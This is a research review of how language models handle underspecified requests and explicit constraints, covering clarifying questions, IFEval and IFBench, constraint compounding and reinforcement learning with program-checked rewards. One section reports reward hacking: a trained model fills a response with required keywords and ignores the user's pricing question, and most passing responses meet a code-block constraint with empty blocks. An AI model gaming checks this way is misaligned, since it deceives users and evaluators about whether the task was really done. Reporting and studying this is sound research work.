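Misreading a request matters more when a model spends many steps on it before the user sees anything. Deep research agents search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, began by studying what people leave out of their queries to these agents. Three junior researchers used an agent for two weeks and rewrote their queries when the answers disappointed them. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query included information missing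 from the first. The added information was most often scope, such as a period or population (45% of the 176), followed by precise terminology (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the queries in three existing benchmarks. They ran three agents on both versions and graded every report against the needs expressed in the complete query. When they removed everything they could, scores fell by 26% to 65%. Scores fell most on ResearchQA, where the score of an agent called DR Tulu dropped from 0.79 to 0.29. Removing only the scope lowered its score to 0.62.

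Citation quality barely changed. With complete queries, 50.5% of the documents that DR Tulu cited supported its claims, compared with 50.9% with the vaguest queries. For GPT-5.4 with search tools, the figures were 70.9% and 68.8%. A user who checks the sources will therefore find no sign that the report answers a different question.

One query asked about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, which was a good answer to the broader question, but its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Fewer of the agents' search terms then came from the user's query, and more came from neither the query nor anything the agent had retrieved, which suggests that the agents filled the gap with what they had learned in training.

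Some loss was inevitable, since no agent could guess that the user had tonsils in mind, so the drop in score doesn't by itself show bad judgement. Stronger evidence is that the agents rarely noted the problem. With the vaguest queries, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked for clarification in at most 2% of runs, and GPT-5.4 in 13% to 18%. In most of the other runs, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

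### Keeping to the words when the context shows more

An agent can also make the opposite mistake of doing exactly what the words say when the evidence shows that the user needs something more. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, and only the confirmation got lost. If the agent adds the module as requested, the retries will charge customers twice.

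The owner didn't ask for double charging, but they hadn't seen the problem, so they didn't rule it out. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish the requirements a user states from those the task has. They read 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. About half (52%) of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project.

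To measure this, they built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. In one condition the instruction stated all five. In the other it covered two at most, and often none, but an agent could discover the rest from the code, the records or its own experiments. A task counted as a success only if the agent met all five. These are the results for four of the eight frontier models they tested:

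| Model | Full instruction | Partial, told to follow it literally | Partial, told to treat it as evidence | Same, after up to four submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% |

Between submissions, a simulated user reported the visible consequences, such as a customer who had paid twice. All eight models scored 53 to 67 points lower on the first submission when the instruction was partial. The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates this loss, since GPT-5.6-Sol still met 49% of the individual requirements, compared with 89% under the full instruction. The partial instructions also probably omit more than most real instructions do.

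Telling the frontier models to treat the instruction as evidence, rather than to follow it literally, raised the share of requirements they met at first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points. So some of their apparent inability comes from following the wording literally, and a sentence or two in the system prompt can change that. Most of the gap to their performance with the full instruction remained, though.

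Liu and colleagues then audited 100 failed attempts from all the models they tested, including four small ones. In 72, the agent had mishandled evidence about the true requirements:

- In 25, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own.
- In 21, it ran a test that displayed the violation, and never fixed it.
- In 11, it repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it.
- In 10, it implemented the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.
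- In 5, it never ran the check that would have settled the matter.

Most of the other failures were breakdowns, such as endlessly repeating the same call, especially in the small models. Only some of the 72 were strictly literal compliance. In the largest group, the model went beyond the instruction and got it wrong, as the research agents did. Going beyond the literal instruction helps only if the agent takes the missing requirements from the project and not from its own assumptions.

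### Does training reward an answer over a question?

A common explanation for why models ask few clarifying questions is that preference training penalises such questions. A question looks incomplete beside a full answer, and a labeller who compares only single replies doesn't see how much better the model's answer would have been after the user clarified.

Suppose ten people ask who won the last World Cup, six of them meaning football and four meaning rugby. A direct answer about football satisfies six of them, while asking which sport they mean and then answering correctly satisfies all ten. But a labeller who has football in mind sees a correct answer next to a clarifying question, and will probably choose the answer.

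Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, offer this explanation as speculation and test a remedy. They simulated several users with different readings of each question. If the model asked something, each simulated user replied and the model answered again. The score of a first reply was the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted:

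$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where $y_i$ is the answer user $i$ wanted and $\hat{y}_i$ is the one they got. Ties went to the direct answer, so the model had no reason to ask needlessly. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did 4% to 5% better when trained on these labels than on ordinary ones, measured by how well their answers covered what the different users wanted. The choice of labels evidently affects whether a model asks useful questions. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't prove that ordinary labels caused the shortage in commercial models.

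Comparing a model before and after preference training gives more direct evidence. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) did this for emotional support conversations in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. Their wider comparison found models 77.5% less likely than humans to clarify, ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other person had said. They conclude that preference training erodes this behaviour. In one pair of Mistral models, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of turns to 16.0% after preference training, a modest drop with overlapping margins of error. Requests for clarification went from 0.5% to 0.9%, far too few to show a change. Because the model hardly ever asked for clarification even before preference training, that stage can't be the whole cause.

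Evaluation may also encourage guessing, because a test that scores only right answers gives no credit for asking a question. Sadi and colleagues found that their two raters had marked many replies as incorrect for simply asking for the missing information, even though the scoring rules said to count such replies separately. The raters agreed closely, so the usual reliability check didn't reveal the mistake, and the researchers later had to relabel 247 replies. Training on labels like these would teach a model to guess.

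### What the remedies cost

The user has the least to do when the model can find the missing information itself. Otherwise, the model can ask the user a question, state an assumption, or answer several readings of the request.

Whether to ask depends on the price of being wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that the model's preferred reading is wrong, $L$ the cost to the user if it is, and $c$ the cost of answering a question. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

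$$qL > c$$

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of misreading a request, and a question takes a minute to answer. If a misreading would waste an hour of an agent's work, asking saves 12 minutes on average. If the user would only have to spend 20 seconds retyping, asking saves four seconds on average and isn't worth the interruption. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* uses a fuller version of this rule for models that query each other, and points out that a question has no value if no possible reply would change what the model does next.

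Pu and colleagues tested agents on long tasks where they could ask a simulated user questions. On 100 tool-use tasks with details removed, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more tasks when they could ask. Over three attempts per task, GPT-5.2 asked about 500 questions and Claude asked 186. The models also adjusted how much they asked to suit the user. When the prompt described the user as a supervisor waiting to help, Claude asked 266 questions and completed 65% of the steps. When it described a busy executive, Claude asked 124 and completed 56%. Neither result is simply better, because the nine-point gain took 142 more questions.

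On the same study's software repair tasks, models differed so much in how often they asked for clarification that no general habit is visible. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Asking bad questions can leave a user worse off than asking none. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports a method that asked questions and was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for always answering directly. After a penalty for each question, its reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for answering directly. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), the reasoning model K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate but a strongly negative reward, because it took so many turns. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, came close to the best possible reward.

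Asking for clarification also doesn't help if the model can't answer the question under any reading. When Baan and colleagues replaced ambiguous questions with clear ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B's rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. They then showed each model ten of its own answers and let it ask for clarification, decline or answer. Accuracy rose by 18.5 points on average with the best prompt for each model, partly because the figure leaves out the questions a model declined. The models were poor at picking which questions to ask about. Of those Gemini asked about, 64% were ambiguous, compared with 54% of those it answered directly. Sometimes a model invented an ambiguity to explain its own inconsistent facts, such as film adaptations that don't exist.

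Stating an assumption avoids the wait for an answer and lets the user spot a misreading, but it didn't measurably improve the research agents' reports. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues tested, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that didn't notice the ambiguity. As the researchers suggest, the agents probably stated assumptions on the vaguest queries, so this isn't evidence that stating them does harm. But if an agent has spent an hour researching the wrong kind of bleeding, the user still has to start again, even if the stated assumption helps explain why.

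Answering several readings works well when each answer is short. A model asked who the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is can reply that Merry Clayton sang on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour, and the user doesn't have to clarify. This works less well in a long report, which has less room for each reading as their number grows. The ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's sample had over four readings each on average. When Wen and colleagues replaced the name of a worm-trapping fungus with "a fungus", DR Tulu covered two kinds of fungal structure and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. For a task of that length, one question at the start would probably have been less trouble for the user.

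## Dropping explicit constraints

A model can infer the right task from a clear request and still break one of the request's stated conditions. For example, a model asked for a product description of under 100 words that avoids the word "innovative" may write a good description of 130 words. Constraints like these are easier to study than unstated wishes because a short program can often check them.

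### How a program checks a response

IFEval has a separate function for each of its 25 types of instruction, which checks a response and returns true or false. To make the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three random instructions to a simple request such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to reword the remaining prompts. They then edited each prompt by hand.

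The test's looser score is based on eight versions of each response, made by keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line. The response passes if any version does. This can be too generous, since a response that exceeds a word limit may pass once its last line is removed. The share of prompts that GPT-4 satisfied in full rose only from 76.9% to 79.3% under the looser score, so formatting marks and extra opening or closing lines explain few of its failures.

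### Constraints that models haven't practised

IFEval soon became too easy to show which good models were better. By mid-2025 many leading models scored over 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. But developers knew which 25 types of constraint it contained, and NVIDIA had used them to generate training data for Nemotron-4. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues therefore built IFBench (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025), which has 58 new types of constraint. One requires every *n*th word to be in French, and another requires two statements for every question. They attached these constraints to 300 previously unpublished requests from real users.

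GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. OpenAI's o3 did much better than most, beating even the models that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained for this purpose. These scores date from July 2025, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Researchers still use both tests, as in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

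Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap between the two scores, but the researchers also deliberately chose difficult constraints. Keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

Rewording familiar constraints is a cleaner test. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a study that gave models several close variants of each IFEval prompt and gave credit only when a model solved all of them. GPT-5, the most robust model, scored 18.3% lower than on the ordinary test, and the largest drop was 61.8%. Some drop is inevitable under this rule because a model that sometimes fails at random has more chances to fail.

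IFBench leaves out some common kinds of constraint. According to *LIFT* (2026), it doesn't test constraints on what a response must say or constraints that apply to only part of a response, such as a word limit for the second paragraph.

### How constraints compound

If a model meets each constraint with probability $p$, independently of the others, it meets all $k$ of them with probability $p^k$. At 95% per constraint, it meets three together 86% of the time and ten together about 60% of the time:

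$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To meet all ten 95% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that $p$ stays the same when the prompt contains more constraints, and that failing one constraint doesn't make failing another more likely. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval between one and ten compatible instructions.

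When they multiplied the rates at which models followed each instruction on its own, their prediction for ten instructions was off by 34 percentage points on average. Using the rates measured with all ten instructions present reduced the error to 2 points. The second assumption therefore held well in their data, but the first did not. Models followed each instruction less often when it was given with others, so the simple calculation overestimates how often they follow all of them.

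In a similar test on code, the effect was extreme for one rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five other rules. One of those required a licence notice, which may have accounted for some of the long lines.

Newer models show the same pattern. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, with one to twelve constraints drawn from 36 types. Averaged over the models, the chance of meeting any one constraint when there are $k$ of them was close to

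$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint therefore made models slightly less likely to meet each of the others. GPT-5.5 met every constraint more than half the time until there were seven, and Claude 4.7 Opus did so until there were six. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer constraints.

Vasileva also found that failures within a response were nearly independent. The average correlation between two constraints was 0.067, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always pass or fail together. The strongest correlations occurred where failing one constraint automatically meant failing another. For instance, a response with the wrong number of sentences also fails an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter.

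The study's main figures seem to contradict this. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, but if failures were independent, the second figure would be under 0.1% ($0.41^8$). Much of the difference can come from averaging over unequal models. Suppose one model meets each constraint 75% of the time and another 7%. Their average is 41%, but the first meets all eight 10% of the time and the second almost never, which averages to 5%. Some constraints also failed together because a refusal to answer breaks most of them at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused in about half of the cases they failed.

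How often models drop a constraint depends on its kind. Models almost always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so only 40% of the time over the whole test. They avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% of the time over the whole test. A model has to keep track of the paragraph count as it writes, while a forbidden word is easy to avoid at every point.

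In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) attribute an important part of the decline to tension between instructions, which grows as instructions are added. Harada et al. and Vasileva both excluded incompatible combinations and still found a decline, so outright contradiction isn't the only cause.

Some of the decline in Vasileva's test came from limits on response length. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when it could write 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096, because its reasoning had been using up the space. Asking models to plan first made no difference. Giving them five attempts helped only about two-fifths as much as it would if the attempts failed independently, because a model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again.

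With much longer lists of rules, models almost always break at least one. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) used 10 to 160 rules, and by 80 rules practically no response from any of the five models met them all, as Kutomanov reports. He also describes a test in which the best of 20 models included only 68% of 500 required words in a business report. His own experiment used the simplest rules he could devise, each replacing one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 of these while getting 95% of the replacements right. The number of instructions a model can handle evidently depends on how demanding each one is.

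### Constraints during mathematical reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to check the constraints, but the added text may also make them more likely to drop some. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, studied this with MathIF, a set of 420 prompts that each combine a maths problem with one to three constraints on the response, such as a length limit, a required language or a fixed closing phrase. The problems range from primary school to competition level.

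Qwen3-14B did best of 23 open reasoning models, meeting all the constraints in 50.7% of prompts. The 32-billion-parameter version did so in 43.8%. Adding constraints also reduced the share of maths problems Qwen3-14B solved from 71.4% to 64.3%.

Fu and colleagues then trained several small models on maths in different ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training on maths | All constraints met | Maths accuracy |
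|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Worked solutions from a stronger model | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small bonus for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Maths training roughly halved this model's adherence in the worst cases. Adherence in the other three models mostly fell by one or two points, which could be due to chance with 420 prompts.

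Models also tended to follow constraints less well when they reasoned for longer. When Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with responses capped at about 1,000 tokens, it met all the constraints 19.1% of the time and scored 28.7% in maths. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens, it met them all 14.3% of the time and scored 39.8% in maths. They also sorted ordinary responses by the length of their reasoning and found lower adherence in the longer ones. Harder problems need more reasoning, however, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Forcing one model to keep reasoning on the same easy problems also lowered its adherence.

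They suggest that after thousands of tokens of reasoning, the model may give the constraint less attention because it is far from the final answer. To test this, they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. The share of prompts on which Qwen3-32B met all the constraints rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Repetition also helps in long conversations. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised adherence by 22.3 points.

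Distance probably does not fully explain why models drop constraints. Training that rewards only correct answers does not reinforce following constraints, and the ability may fade as other abilities do in narrow tuning. The effect of the small format bonus in the table above fits this explanation, but the bonus made almost no difference to the two models that specialised in maths.

Evidence from other models suggests that reasoning doesn't have to harm adherence. Harada and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 followed multiple instructions better than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, and that o3-mini did best at its highest reasoning effort. DeepSeek-R1 went through the instructions one by one in its reasoning. On AdvancedIF, the expert-written test described earlier, GPT-5 with reasoning passed 77.9% of the conversations, according to Kutomanov. These tests don't use maths problems,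 so they can't show that newer models would do well on MathIF. They do suggest that the trade-off depends on the training. In the models that Fu and colleagues trained themselves, that training was all about solving maths problems. (The instructions in MathIF only add conditions to the usual task, unlike those Farajidizaji and Raina used, which reverse it.)

### Training on program-checked rewards

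A program that can test a model can also train it. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from a public instruction-tuning dataset and added up to six constraints to each. They used IFEval's types and 29 new ones, but none from IFBench. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the programs check every constraint in each response. The reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the checker's verdict on constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the developers choose. If a passed check counts as 1 and both settings are 1, a response that meets three of four constraints earns 3. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely.

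This raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The IFBench constraints were new to the model, so it had learned something more general than how to satisfy 25 specific constraints. Training with several constraints per prompt worked better than training with one, even though the test prompts contain at most three.

The skill was still partly tied to the training examples. For instance, when the researchers trained the model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, it did worse than when the ranges overlapped. They also compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation, using the same prompts and checkers. GRPO scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7 against 79.7) but only about one point higher on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3).

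### Satisfying the checker instead of the user

This training can teach a model to meet the constraints and ignore the request. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, several keywords such as "shoulder", and the word "interview" at least five times. The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and did not address the pricing problem.

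The damage showed up in general quality as well. GPT-4.1 judged how well responses answered the request when it couldn't see the constraints, and it preferred those from before the training. The Tülu model's score on the preference test AlpacaEval 2 also fell by more than a third. To limit this, the researchers added a reward model that scores the whole response. If $V$ is the reward from the checkers and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

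$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

If each constraint counts for one point, a string of keywords that meets all four now earns 3.5, while a good answer that meets three earns 4. A good answer that meets only two earns 3, which is still less than the keywords earn.

| Tülu 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
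|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Program-checked rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Program-checked rewards and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward restored most of the lost quality but undid much of the progress on constraints, especially unfamiliar ones. Some conflict between quality and artificial constraints is unavoidable. A tiramisu recipe that never uses a word twice will be a poor recipe, and the user may prefer that the model break the rule. But a model can include the word "shoulder" in a response that calculates a price without making the calculation worse.

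Models also exploit loopholes in tests. One constraint in Vasileva's study required code blocks, and 82.4% of the responses that passed it contained empty ones. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 100%. A high checker score is therefore good evidence of adherence only if someone has also read the responses.

### Errors in professional work

Prompts with a dozen arbitrary constraints are rare in most jobs, so these tests exaggerate how often dropped constraints spoil a response. Dropped constraints can matter more for agents, whose instructions are often long. *AGENTIF* (2025) took instructions from real agent applications and found that adherence generally fell as the instructions got longer or had more constraints. According to Kutomanov, even the best model completely followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

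But a model can fail at a job for many other reasons. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, gave nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks at invented companies, such as reconciling two sets of records. Accountants wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. The three best models met only 51% to 56% of the criteria on average. The researchers took 74 of these models' low-scoring runs from July 2026 and had a language model assign each one a cause of failure:

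| Cause | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | 21 | 13 | 53 |
| Gathering information | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Following or understanding instructions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Planning and reflection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 28 | 22 | 74 |

Failures to follow instructions made up 8 of the 74, or 11%. In five, the model ignored a requirement stated in the prompt, and in the other three it missed an implied one. Reasoning errors were far more common. In one, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds.

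With only 74 runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%, even if the runs were a random sample of failures, and the differences between the three models mean very little. The researchers also chose runs with low scores, which probably excluded runs that were good except for one dropped requirement. The prompts were short and left the method to the model, so it had few explicit constraints to break. For work like this, better accounting judgement would prevent many more failures than following the prompt more strictly.
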